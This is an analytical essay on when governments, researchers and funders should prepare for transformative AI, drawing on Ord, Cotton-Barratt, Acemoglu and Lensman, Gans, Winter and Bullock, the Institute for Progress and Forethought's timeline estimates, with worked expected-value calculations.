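
The economist Joshua Gans gives two examples in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024). Electric and petrol cars competed at the start of the twentieth century, and petrol won. People have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers. In nuclear power, heavy-water reactors were at first cheaper to run and probably safer than light-water ones. But light-water reactors were used in submarines, private companies then adopted them, and the design was widespread by the time safety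 fears stopped new construction after the Three Mile Island accident.

Late correction isn't always this hard. Governments could phase out leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer after the harm was clear, because industry could develop substitutes that did the same job. Some uses of AI can be corrected in the same way, such as when a hospital replaces one scheduling tool with another, but publishing a dangerous model's weights is much harder to correct.

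Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. A government can apply this to AI by asking how long each preparation takes and how hard it would be to undo.

### Which work to do early

In 2014, Toby Ord considered the same choice for people who want to reduce the risk of human extinction. He argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that we are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then discover that another part of AI was more dangerous, that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that policy mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

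Other work loses value if people put it off. Finding out that a whole field is heading in the wrong direction helps more in its second year than in its twentieth. Training is worth more early in a career because there are more years to use it. Recruitment can compound, and Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Building up money, skills and political influence also depends less on foresight, since people can redirect them when they learn what the problem is.

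Some projects also have stages that must be done in order, as when builders finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. Adding workers to these projects doesn't help much. Ord was least sure about this reason for starting early, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years.

Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and putting more effort into specific research after that. In a survey at the time, the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040. Ord made exceptions even for that first decade, because some early research is needed to find out whether a risk is real, and a movement that never produces anything concrete will struggle to raise money or attract academics. The decade ended in 2024, so his essay is no longer a good reason to put off specific research on AI.

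Nearsightedness, or not knowing what a risk will look like, favours later work. Cotton-Barratt (2015) concluded in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that not knowing when a risk will arrive favours earlier work, all else being equal. Work finished in 2028 can help with a shock in 2030 or 2040, but work finished in 2035 can help only with the later one. A team of capable model testers is useful under both kinds of uncertainty, because it can be ready early and can change what it tests.

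### The deadline is the first shock

Suppose a government believes that human-level AI will arrive in 2045 and wants a new public body to deal with advanced AI. The body takes six years to build. If work starts in 2027, the body will be ready in 2033, twelve years before human-level AI. But if the lead-up to human-level AI lasts fifteen years, the first large shock comes in 2030, three years before the body is ready.

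The latest safe start is the date of the shock minus the lead time:

| Preparation | Lead time | Latest start for a shock in 2030 | Latest start for human-level AI in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple reporting rule (illustration) | 1 year | 2029 | 2044 |
| A book that changes how people think | 5 years | 2025 | 2040 |
| The new public body (illustration) | 6 years | 2024 | 2039 |
| A high-voltage power line in the United States | 10 years | 2020 | 2035 |

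The five-year figure for a book is Ord's estimate and includes finding a publisher and waiting for readers to act on the book. The ten-year figure for a power line comes from a Department of Energy review cited by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

A body that misses the first shock is still useful, because it would have twelve years to deal with later shocks before human-level AI arrived. The government could also set up a small temporary team by 2029, with experts on loan from companies and universities, while it built the permanent body. The government can't reasonably conclude from the 2045 date that it has until 2039 to begin.

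Nobody knows when the shock will come. Ord shows how to plan for that uncertainty in his 2026 essay for Forethought. He used to think there was no time to write another book. Then he noticed that he saw only a 20% chance of transformative AI arriving within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of the value it would have if time were no problem. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, about half the time it is still their best option after accounting for the risk of being too late.

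The 80% figure depends on the forecast. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the world will change within five years should count only 40% of the book's value, so the book would have to be two and a half times as good as a project with immediate benefits to be equally worthwhile. Preparations for the first shock have an earlier deadline than preparations for transformative AI, which lowers their value further. But few projects lose all their value as soon as a deadline passes, so these discounts are usually too large.

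### How likely does a shock have to be?

Suppose a government can build the capacity to handle an AI shock at a cost of 2, in whatever units it likes. If the capacity exists beforehand, it prevents a loss of 10. If the government waits and a shock comes, it suffers the loss and then has to build the capacity anyway. If *p* is the chance of a shock:

Cost of preparing = 2

Expected cost of waiting = *p* × (10 + 2) = 12*p*

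Preparing has a lower expected cost than waiting when 12*p* is more than 2, so when *p* is above 1 in 6, or about 17%. A minister who thinks a shock probably won't happen can therefore still have a good reason to prepare for it. At a 25% chance, for example, waiting has an expected cost of 3, compared with 2 for preparing.

The example assumes that the capacity is ready in time, works perfectly, and costs the same before and after a shock. It also assumes that the capacity does no good in quiet years and never does harm. Changing these assumptions can change the answer a lot.

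If the capacity prevents only a share *e* of the loss, preparing costs 2 + 10*p*(1 − *e*), and it wins when:

*p* > 1 / (1 + 5*e*)

A capacity that prevents half of the loss from a shock is worth building early if the chance of a shock is above 29%. If it prevents a fifth, the chance has to be above 50%. If it arrives after the shock, it prevents none of that loss (*e* is zero), and starting before the shock gains nothing unless it also helps with later shocks.

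The government might also build the wrong thing. If there's a chance *m* that the capacity turns out to be useless in a shock and the government has to start again, preparing wins when:

*p* > 1 / (6 × (1 − *m*))

For a flexible team with a 20% chance of being useless, the threshold is about 21%. For a specialised programme with a 90% chance of being useless (roughly Ord's pessimistic view of specific early research), the threshold is above 100%, so the programme is never worth building early at this price.

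Finally, waiting might bring useful evidence. Suppose there's a chance *w* that a clear warning comes early enough to build the capacity before the shock, and that there are no false alarms. Waiting then costs *p* × (12 − 10*w*), and preparing wins when:

*p* > 1 / (6 − 5*w*)

With a 50% chance of a timely warning, the threshold is 29%, and with a 90% chance it rises to 67%. So a good warning system is a strong reason to wait. But the warning has to come early enough to leave time to prepare. The body that takes six years to build would have needed a warning by 2024 to be ready for a shock in 2030.

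Waiting also probably won't produce much evidence by itself. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the existing evidence on automated AI research was not good enough to forecast how it would develop, and that nearly all of this evidence depended on what companies chose to release. METR has since had much better access to Anthropic, but the public can't see most of what it learned. A government that wants to wait for evidence may first have to create the reporting rules and testing teams that would supply it.

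### Paying for the slow parts first

A government can start with the preparations that take longest, such as establishing legal authority and hiring a core staff, and leave the rest until it knows more.

Say the slow parts cost 0.5, leaving 1.5 to pay later. Because the remaining work is quicker, the chance of getting a warning in time to finish it rises from 20% to 80%. The expected cost is:

0.5 + *p* × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 11.5) = 0.5 + 3.5*p*

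| Chance of a shock | Build everything now | Build the slow parts now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.25 | 5.00 |

With these numbers, building only the slow parts now is the cheapest choice if the chance of a shock is between about 8% and 43%. Many people who disagree about timelines would give estimates within that range. The numbers are invented, and a government would gain little from building the slow parts separately if they cost nearly as much as the whole thing. But many of the slow steps in AI policy are fairly cheap, because the delay comes from recruitment, legislation and building trust with companies.

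### What economic models add

Economists have studied how quickly society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Adopting it slowly is another way of waiting for evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which every industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology might cause a disaster, and industries that are using it at the time might be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. An industry should adopt the technology when:

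Gain from one year's use > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck with it

*μ* is the chance that a disaster will ever come, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it's coming, and *η* is the chance that the industry can't switch back. In the paper's example these are 20%, 5% and 50%, so the right-hand side starts at 0.5% of the loss. Evidence builds up slowly, since ten years without a disaster reduce *μ* only to about 13%, and twenty years to about 8%.

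The best path in this example is therefore very gradual. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, every industry stays on the old one for about the first 18 years under their formula, and full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it does grows with its abilities. Rapid improvement also makes a short delay less important, because most of the benefits lie further in the future. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement favours faster adoption instead.

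These results don't transfer directly to a takeoff. To keep the value of the future finite, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the technology's growth rate stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% in their example. Even a slow takeoff, by Christiano's test, would bring growth several times faster than 4%. I wouldn't use the 40 or 60 years as a guide to AI policy, though the argument for caution about irreversible steps doesn't depend on those figures.

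Gans changes the assumption about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman let society learn about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology. In his model, people learn only by using it. If a share *I* of the economy has used it for one period and no harm has appeared, the chance that it is harmful becomes:

*μ*(1 − *I*) / (*μ*(1 − *I*) + 1 − *μ*)

If the chance starts at 20%, use by a tenth of the economy lowers it to 18%, use by half to 11%, and use by everyone to zero. A ban of any length leaves it at 20%. Slow adoption therefore delays the evidence that would justify faster adoption.

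Gans finds that, in many of the cases he considers, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting a technology in advance, because companies then consider the possible harm when they decide what to adopt. He also finds that regulators may do better to put more research into the leading technology than to spread it across alternatives. If the leading technology gets good enough, using it may be worthwhile even if it turns out to be harmful.

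Learning from use is a good argument for faster adoption if the harm appears quickly, starts small, and stops when people stop using the technology. A company can try a customer-service chatbot for a month and then switch it off. The argument fails for AI that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first clear evidence of harm might be an epidemic. No AI company could pay for the damage from a large epidemic, so the threat of liability would have less effect than it does in Gans's model.

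Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a regulator could keep the technology out of the industries where it might do the most harm until the risk has fallen, and let other industries use it freely. They show that such a rule can always improve on leaving companies alone. A single tax on all use can slow adoption but can't change which industries go first, and companies may start with the wrong ones. For example, a social network could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even if the result were disastrous for democracy.

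They also point out that faster adoption can become the best policy if regulation prevents misuse. Good preparation may therefore let a government allow AI use sooner. A government that waited has to choose between a crude ban and allowing AI use without adequate safeguards.

### "Radical optionality"

The best-developed plan for funding the slow parts of preparation first is *Radical Optionality*, by the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026). They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that its military uses will eventually force governments to get involved, and that the necessary institutions take years to build.

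| Measure | What the government gains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public transparency rules | Outside experts can check companies' safety plans | Companies can't publish trade secrets |
| Confidential reports | Details about risks that are too sensitive to publish | Officials have to keep them secure |
| Audits | Proof that companies follow their own plans | A heavier burden than reporting |
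| Whistleblower protection | Warnings from inside companies | Some frivolous lawsuits and leaks |
| Information sharing | Agencies and allies can respond together | Secrecy and competition law |
| Flexible rules and definitions | Faster updates as AI changes | Unelected officials get more power |
| Testing of models | Evidence and trained testers | Needs scarce experts |
| Security for model weights | Stolen models don't undermine other rules | Spies working for foreign governments are hard to stop |
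| Better hiring | Staff who can act in an emergency | Companies pay far more |
| No broad ban on state AI laws | States can act while Congress doesn't | Rules may differ between states |

Confidential reporting offers the most benefit relative to its burden. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on, so even a preparation that places little burden on companies may not survive an election.

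Whistleblower protection also requires few resources, and it fills a gap in current law. California's law on advanced AI protects only staff whose job involves catastrophic risks, but an engineer on another team might notice a problem. A federal bill would protect people who report serious dangers even when no one has broken a law, which is important because few laws cover AI.

Hiring is the measure to start first, because all the others depend on it. Companies can pay many times a government salary, and American federal hiring is slow. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

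Security standards would start out voluntary for companies, except those that want government grants and contracts. That keeps the burden low, but a company that doesn't need government money could ignore them. The advice on state laws is mostly meant to keep options open. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so if it blocked state AI rules without replacing them, it might take years to write its own.

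Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on these measures. They argue that a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the cost even if the money was otherwise wasted. The same argument would justify nearly any programme described as AI safety. The shortage of experts is also a bigger constraint than money. Few people can test advanced models, and those working on a low-value project are unavailable for better ones.

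The plan has a more serious weakness if timelines are very short, because good options help only if a government uses one in time. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might stop being enough once transformative AI is imminent. They wrote in April, seven months before METR's report on Anthropic. Anyone who now expects fully automated AI research in 2027 has much less reason to delay binding rules.

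### The 23 "low-regret" recommendations

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress responded in August with 23 measures meant to be worth taking whether or not pacing turns out to be necessary. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

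They set five tests for a measure. It should deal only with AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it shouldn't slow the spread of existing AI. It should cost little or be useful anyway if AI research isn't automated. It shouldn't put more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, and it shouldn't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

| Area | Recommendations | Useful without automated AI research? | Possible regret |
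|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | Companies publish more about AI research and its automation; Congress requires risk plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and documents on how models should behave | Yes | Rivals may learn from what companies publish |
| **Government capacity** | Fund the national testing centre; give agencies clear roles; improve intelligence on foreign AI and protection from spies | Yes | Competition for scarce staff |
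| **Risk management** | Write guidelines for very rapid AI progress | Partly | Thresholds may go out of date |
| **Verification** | Set up a consortium with industry; share test hardware; offer prizes; build a verifiable data centre; fund research; monitor foreign computing power | Partly | Wasted if nobody wants an agreement |
| **Resilience** | Improve cybersecurity; improve biosecurity | Yes | Very little |
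| **American lead** | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment; tighten controls on chips; stop rivals copying models through their answers; track chip sales; secure model weights; expand electricity supply; make data centres easier to build | Mixed | Rivals may build their own supply, and AI may advance faster |
| **International cooperation** | Discuss guidelines and verification with China; work with other national AI institutes | Yes | Talks may achieve nothing |

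The resilience measures pass the tests most easily. Cyberattacks are already happening, and the Institute for Progress proposes using AI to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers exploit them. It also wants $80 million a year for an early-warning system that looks for new pathogens in travellers, hospitals and wastewater. Even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon, that system would be useful in an ordinary pandemic.

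Funding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, is almost as easy to defend. The Institute for Progress wants it to have 184 staff, at least $84 million a year, and direct access to a senior official. Giving agencies clear roles costs much less, since the White House can do it by order, and it would avoid an argument during an emergency about who is in charge.

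The transparency measures are more mixed. Incident reports and whistleblower protection have the same advantages as in Winter and Bullock's plan. Asking companies to publish how much of their research is done by AI would help everyone forecast, but the Institute for Progress would leave this voluntary, and a company that is far ahead may not want to share that information.

Guidelines for very rapid progress would set in advance the level of risk at which a company should move people and computing power from automated research to safety work or products. The exact thresholds could be out of date within a year or two, but the people who met to write the guidelines would learn who disagrees about what. In a crisis, officials could also update an existing document faster than they could start a new one.

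Verification is the clearest example of work that takes a long time to prepare. If the United States and China ever agree to limit dangerous AI research, each will want to check what the other is doing without seeing its secrets. One method would record a data centre's power use to work out what kind of job its chips are running. Another would rerun a small sample of the computation to check it against what the owner reported. Neither method is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. Shared test hardware could cost tens of millions of dollars, which is cheap if it makes an agreement possible. Without such methods, leaders who wanted limits would have to rely on intrusive inspections or on shutting down whole data centres.

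Tighter chip controls are a much less obvious case, because they are low-regret only for people who are fairly confident in short timelines. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and a lead of about eight months, and that in the best case its measures could extend the lead to more than two years. That would be very valuable if human-level AI arrived in 2028. But in his essay for Forethought, Ord warns that by 2035 the controls may have backfired by giving China a reason to build a strong chip industry of its own and thirteen years to do it.

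Securing model weights is easier to recommend. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate of $37–50 million for a small, highly secure data centre and $277–345 million for a larger one. Either centre would protect dangerous models from theft and give the government a safer place to test them. The proposals to expand electricity supply and build data centres faster would help the economy, but they would also provide the computing power for faster AI development. Someone who thinks AI is already moving too quickly could deeply regret them.

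The best measures to start with are probably incident reporting, whistleblower protection, a stronger testing body and better security for model weights, all of which appear in both plans. Winter and Bullock put more weight on avoiding regulation, and the Institute for Progress puts more on staying ahead of China, so their agreement doesn't depend on a shared view of where AI policy should end up.

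### What acting early can cost

An early rule can be out of date before it does any good. In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released one of the best reasoning models, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor had already vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another to change the threshold. Congress did enact the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which dealt with home taping, just before personal computers made most of the act irrelevant.

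Letting an agency update the definition would help, and earlier versions of SB 1047 allowed this. Legislators probably added the fixed threshold to reassure small companies that the law would never apply to them. Companies can plan around a fixed rule without having to trust whoever runs the agency in five years.

Misuse of power is harder to fix with good drafting. Winter and Bullock think that, in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the government used powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in contract talks. Such powers could be valuable in a real emergency, but because they can be misused, Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their plan and concentrated on information, testing and staff. These measures are safer, though a government that knows exactly what the most powerful models can do is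 also better placed to abuse those models.

The earlier calculation can include the risk of misuse. If the new capacity has a 5% chance of being misused and the harm would be 20, its expected cost rises from 2 to 3. The same risk applies if the government builds the capacity after a shock, so preparing now is better when *p* is above 3/13, or about 23%, up from 17%. A larger harm could easily reverse the decision, which is why courts and legislatures need to be able to check these powers from the start.

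People who call for early action can also lose credibility. Ord notes that when someone names a year, most listeners treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although it was meant as an illustration. If human-level AI takes until 2045, officials may have stopped listening well before the preparations are finished.

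Advocates can reduce this risk by basing their argument on how long preparation takes. "This team takes six years to build, and there's a one in four chance that we'll need it by then" remains reasonable even if six quiet years go by. It also helps if the team does something useful every year. A testing body that regularly finds flaws in hospital software can point to them when a finance minister asks in 2034 why the country is still paying for it.

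## Should effort be aimed at early arrival or late arrival?

People who can already do safety research or advise an AI company should mostly plan for early arrival. Funders and people working on slow reforms have more reason to plan for later dates. These groups can agree about when human-level AI will probably arrive and still be right to plan for different years, because they can do the most good under different timelines.

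### Probability times leverage

Leverage is how much good an effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be the true one. To decide how much a scenario should count in planning, multiply its leverage by its probability:

Weight = probability of the scenario × leverage of the effort in that scenario

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and a research team could cut the risk of disaster by 3 percentage points in that case. If AI arrives late, the team could cut the risk by only 0.5 points, because many other people would be working on the problem by then. Multiplying each reduction by its probability gives 0.6 points for early arrival and 0.4 for late arrival, so the team should plan mainly for early arrival even though it is only a quarter as likely. Work that helps in both cases has a value equal to the sum of the two products.

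The rule is to maximise expected benefit, which is different from minimising regret. Suppose one plan is worth 10 if AI arrives early and nothing if it arrives late, while another is worth nothing early and 4 late. With the same probabilities, the first has an expected value of 2 and the second 3.2. Someone who wanted to minimise their worst possible regret would choose the first, because the most they could miss is 4, compared with 10 under the second. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview, lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact as a mistake.

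### Research for a fast takeoff, strategy for a slow one

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord applied this kind of reasoning to takeoff speed. They expected a slow takeoff to make the danger visible, and thought public support for dealing with it could match or exceed support for action on climate change. That might bring hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Researchers would also know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable.

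They concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on fast takeoff, because few people will have worked on the problem in that case and each contribution will count for more. But they also concluded that anyone who can influence the speed of takeoff should generally try to slow it.

A simple calculation shows how strong the first conclusion can be. Assume that the value of one more researcher falls in proportion to the total amount of work, which is what happens if every doubling of the work adds the same amount to the chance of success. If a slow takeoff draws 100 times as much work, a researcher's leverage is 1 in a fast takeoff and 0.01 in a slow one. With a 10% chance of fast takeoff:

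Weight of fast takeoff = 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

Weight of slow takeoff = 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009

Fast takeoff outweighs slow takeoff by about 11 to 1. It keeps the greater weight as long as its probability is above about 1%.

Strategy is different because it can change how likely a fast takeoff is. If the chance of a good outcome is 60% after a fast takeoff and 80% after a slow one, a policy that lowers the chance of a fast takeoff from 50% to 40% raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points. An official who assumed a fast takeoff would overlook this benefit.

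Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example is AI that imitates the structure of the brain. It would be harder to understand and control, which is a serious drawback if takeoff is fast. But such AI might also be less able to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this might be reason enough to prefer it. They also warned that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI could encourage people to build it. AI companies are now automating their own research, though nobody has shown that they got the idea from safety researchers.

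A slow takeoff would probably leave several competing developers instead of one, because companies would license copies of their AI and rivals would have time to catch up. That could keep the balance of power closer to today's and make one faulty system less likely to cause a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure that a slow takeoff would be better overall.

### Does a later crowd make early work redundant?

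The 11 to 1 result depends on how quickly extra work loses its value. If the value of one more researcher falls only with the square root of the total, 100 times as much work cuts leverage to a tenth. The weights are then almost equal, at 0.10 and 0.09. If extra work doesn't lose value at all, the weights favor slow takeoff by 9 to 1.

There's a decent argument for the steeper fall. Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. If it is equally likely to need 10 to 100 researcher-years, 100 to 1,000, or any other tenfold range, then the chance that one more researcher-year solves it is inversely proportional to the work already done.

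A commenter on the 2014 essay asked whether the answer also depends on how close people are to solving the problem. If solving it takes 5,000 researcher-years and a fast takeoff allows only 100, one more researcher-year achieves nothing, while in a slow takeoff it might be enough to complete the solution. Someone replied that this does change the result, but only modestly, because no estimate of the difficulty is reliable enough to rule out the easier cases.

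Early work can also direct what later researchers do, which is a bigger problem for the argument. If people do 100 researcher-years of work before a fast takeoff and 10,000 before the end of a slow one, an early researcher who makes the later work 1% more useful adds the equivalent of 100 researcher-years. That raises their leverage in a slow takeoff from 0.01 to 1, and slow takeoff then outweighs fast takeoff by 9 to 1. Few people have that much influence. Solving a problem that later researchers would have solved in a week doesn't provide it, but founding a research field or deciding what a national testing body measures might.

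Policy work doesn't have the same diminishing returns as research. A third expert may add little to a committee that already has two, but one more vote will pass a bill that is one vote short. Since a shock also draws in opponents, an additional supporter may matter more after one. And policymakers may neglect a fast takeoff because nothing visible has persuaded them to act, in which case an adviser would have little influence even with few rivals for their attention.

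In his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from takeoff speed to dates. He thought people might be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even though he considered them relatively unlikely, because there would be no time to deal with them later. A team can work on short-timeline problems until 2028 and then switch if AI hasn't arrived, but a team that starts with the long-timeline problems can't go back. This is a good reason to do short-timeline work first when the other work can wait, but it doesn't apply to preparations that take so long they have to start now.

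Early arrival is also less neglected than it was when Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote, because some of the people expected to take up the problem later have already done so. AI companies' own employees want help with pacing automated research, and the House has an AI safety caucus.

### What other people will do anyway

Takeoff speed also affects what work is needed. In a fast takeoff, the danger from AI may never become much more obvious than it is now, so the people who already worry about it have to do most of the safety research and solve a technical problem before time runs out.

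In a slow takeoff, companies meet many of the same problems in weaker products and have commercial reasons to fix them. A bank won't keep paying for an AI agent that ignores its instructions. The early researcher's job is to predict which problems companies will neglect and start on those. For instance, companies will use one AI model to check another's answers, since they already have the models. A researcher who finds when both models make the same mistake probably adds more than one who proposes the check.

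The same reasoning applies to policy. Governments will probably respond to AI fraud and failures of public services without much encouragement. They are less likely to fund ways to verify compliance with a treaty that doesn't exist yet, or to develop rules to stop a small group from using AI to seize power.

But some problems are worth trying to solve early even if a slow takeoff is certain. If safety research needs eleven years however many people work on it, starting when a ten-year takeoff begins is too late. If the current way of building AI could never be made safe, it would be far better to learn this now than in five years. People also take time to accept new ideas, as geologists did with plate tectonics, which took decades. Concern about bias in machine learning spread in about five years, but agreeing that something is a problem is much easier than agreeing on what every developer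 must do about it.

### Forethought's three dates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely leader** | One of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, possibly China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
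| **The world by then** | Much like today's, with limited use of AI outside software | Nearly a decade of experience with AI at today's level or better | AI is a deep part of the economy and society |
| **Takeoff afterwards** | Fast, mostly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still, with time to use human-level AI workers |
| **Safety groups** | Plenty of money but little time to spend it | Time to train people and start organisations | Twenty more years of learning, but perhaps little influence if the leading developers are in China |

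The researchers then separate two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI seizes control from people. The other is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing coups or protecting public debate. Let *S* be the chance of avoiding a takeover and *V* the value of the future if people do avoid it. Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a forum version of the note, measures *V* on a scale from 0, for a takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future. The expected value is *S* × *V*, and an effort can raise either part:

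Gain from preventing takeover = increase in *S* × *V*

Gain from improving the future otherwise = *S* × increase in *V*

Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.005 if *V* is 0.5, but only 0.002 if *V* is 0.2. So people who work on preventing takeover should care how well the future would go if they succeeded. Similarly, preventing a coup does less good if AI is likely to take over anyway.

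Two of the researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated *V* for the three dates by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that there has been no takeover and that the steps above it have gone well.

| Probability | Mia: 2027, 2035, 2045 | Will: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything is avoided | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or pandemic | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
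| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16.0%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Those people don't go wrong in reflecting on their values or in bargaining with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| **Published value of *V*** | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

By these estimates, the future is worth about 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and about 55–90% more than on the 2045 one. The main problem with the 2027 timeline is that a very fast takeoff could let a few people seize power, while on the 2045 timeline it is that authoritarian governments, especially China's, have more influence.

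### Why a researcher, a funder and a reformer get different answers

A reduction in takeover risk on the 2027 timeline has to be about 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as one on the 2035 timeline to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well achieve the larger reduction. On short timelines, skilled people are scarcer than money, and fewer outsiders have time to join.

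Forethought suggests that funders, by contrast, concentrate on arrival dates closer to 2035. It's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, because new organisations have to find leaders and train staff. With more time and a slower takeoff, a funder might also be able to pay for human-level AI researchers. Once AI can do a job, the funder can employ as many copies as it can afford without recruiting anybody.

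Waiting also lets money and organisations grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown 10–25% a year. Over nine years, that would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5. But if everyone else's spending on AI safety grows just as fast, and the value of extra work falls in proportion to the total, the funder gains nothing by waiting. Saving is worthwhile only if the funder's money grows faster than the field or better opportunities appear later.

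Forethought tentatively recommends that people who want to improve the future in other ways focus on about 2045. A takeover is less likely then because there will have been more safety research and takeoff will probably be slower, so their improvements are more likely to matter. On the other hand, today's AI learns from human writing, which may make it easier to align than some later kind of AI, and the safety community has close ties to the leading companies that it could later lose. Forethought couldn't tell whether *V* itself would be easier to raise early or late.

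The three answers so far cover only leverage, which still has to be multiplied by probability. The next table does this with Forethought's rough relative values for the future (1, 1.4 and 0.8) in the first two rows. All the other numbers are invented.

| Who | Leverage: 2027, 2035, 2045 | Weights if the chances are 30%, 35%, 35% | Weights if the chances are 60%, 25%, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researcher** | 2.0, 1.4, 0.4 | **0.60**, 0.49, 0.14 | **1.20**, 0.35, 0.06 |
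| **Funder** | 0.5, 1.4, 0.8 | 0.15, **0.49**, 0.28 | 0.30, **0.35**, 0.12 |
| **Reformer** | 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.18, 0.26, **0.30** | **0.36**, 0.19, 0.13 |

With the first set of chances, each of them should aim at a different date. The second set is closer to what Lifland and colleagues expected after METR's report. With it, the reformer appears to do best by switching to 2027, but the table assumes the reformer can raise *V* as much by 2027 as by 2045. If the reform takes six years, its leverage in 2027 is zero, and 2035 gets the most weight.

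Forethought argued that work to prevent takeover probably had the most leverage if AI research was two to ten years from full automation, but the end of 2027 is now only about a year away. METR's report made that date look more likely, but people can do less before then than they could have in January. People with a finished proposal or a working safety technique should probably put more weight on 2027 than they did in January, while those who would first have to found an organisation have less reason to do so.

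### How much the estimates depend on judgement

Mia and Will describe several of their figures as guesses they can't fully explain. Mia gives a 57% chance that enough people with good values have power on the 2027 timeline, while Will gives 16%. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because the comparison between dates depends on ratios, which stay the same if the figure for every date is lower by the same proportion. But Forethought admits that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first.

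One published number also looks wrong. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this makes her future worth about 75% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2045 one, instead of 93% more, but doesn't change the ranking of the dates.

The assumption about China makes much more difference. On the 2045 timeline, Mia gives China a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate every other country. If it does, she thinks there's about a 50% chance that a handful of people end up in control of nearly everything. For an American lead at the same date, she puts the risk of a coup at 7%.

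If the risk were 7% in both countries, her chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power on the 2045 timeline would rise from 75% to about 94%. Her 2045 figures for values and reflection are also low partly because she expects China to have more influence. If those figures were the same as in 2035, and a Chinese lead were no riskier than an American one at either date, *V* would be about 0.31 for 2035 and 0.32 for 2045, so medium timelines would no longer have an advantage over long ones.

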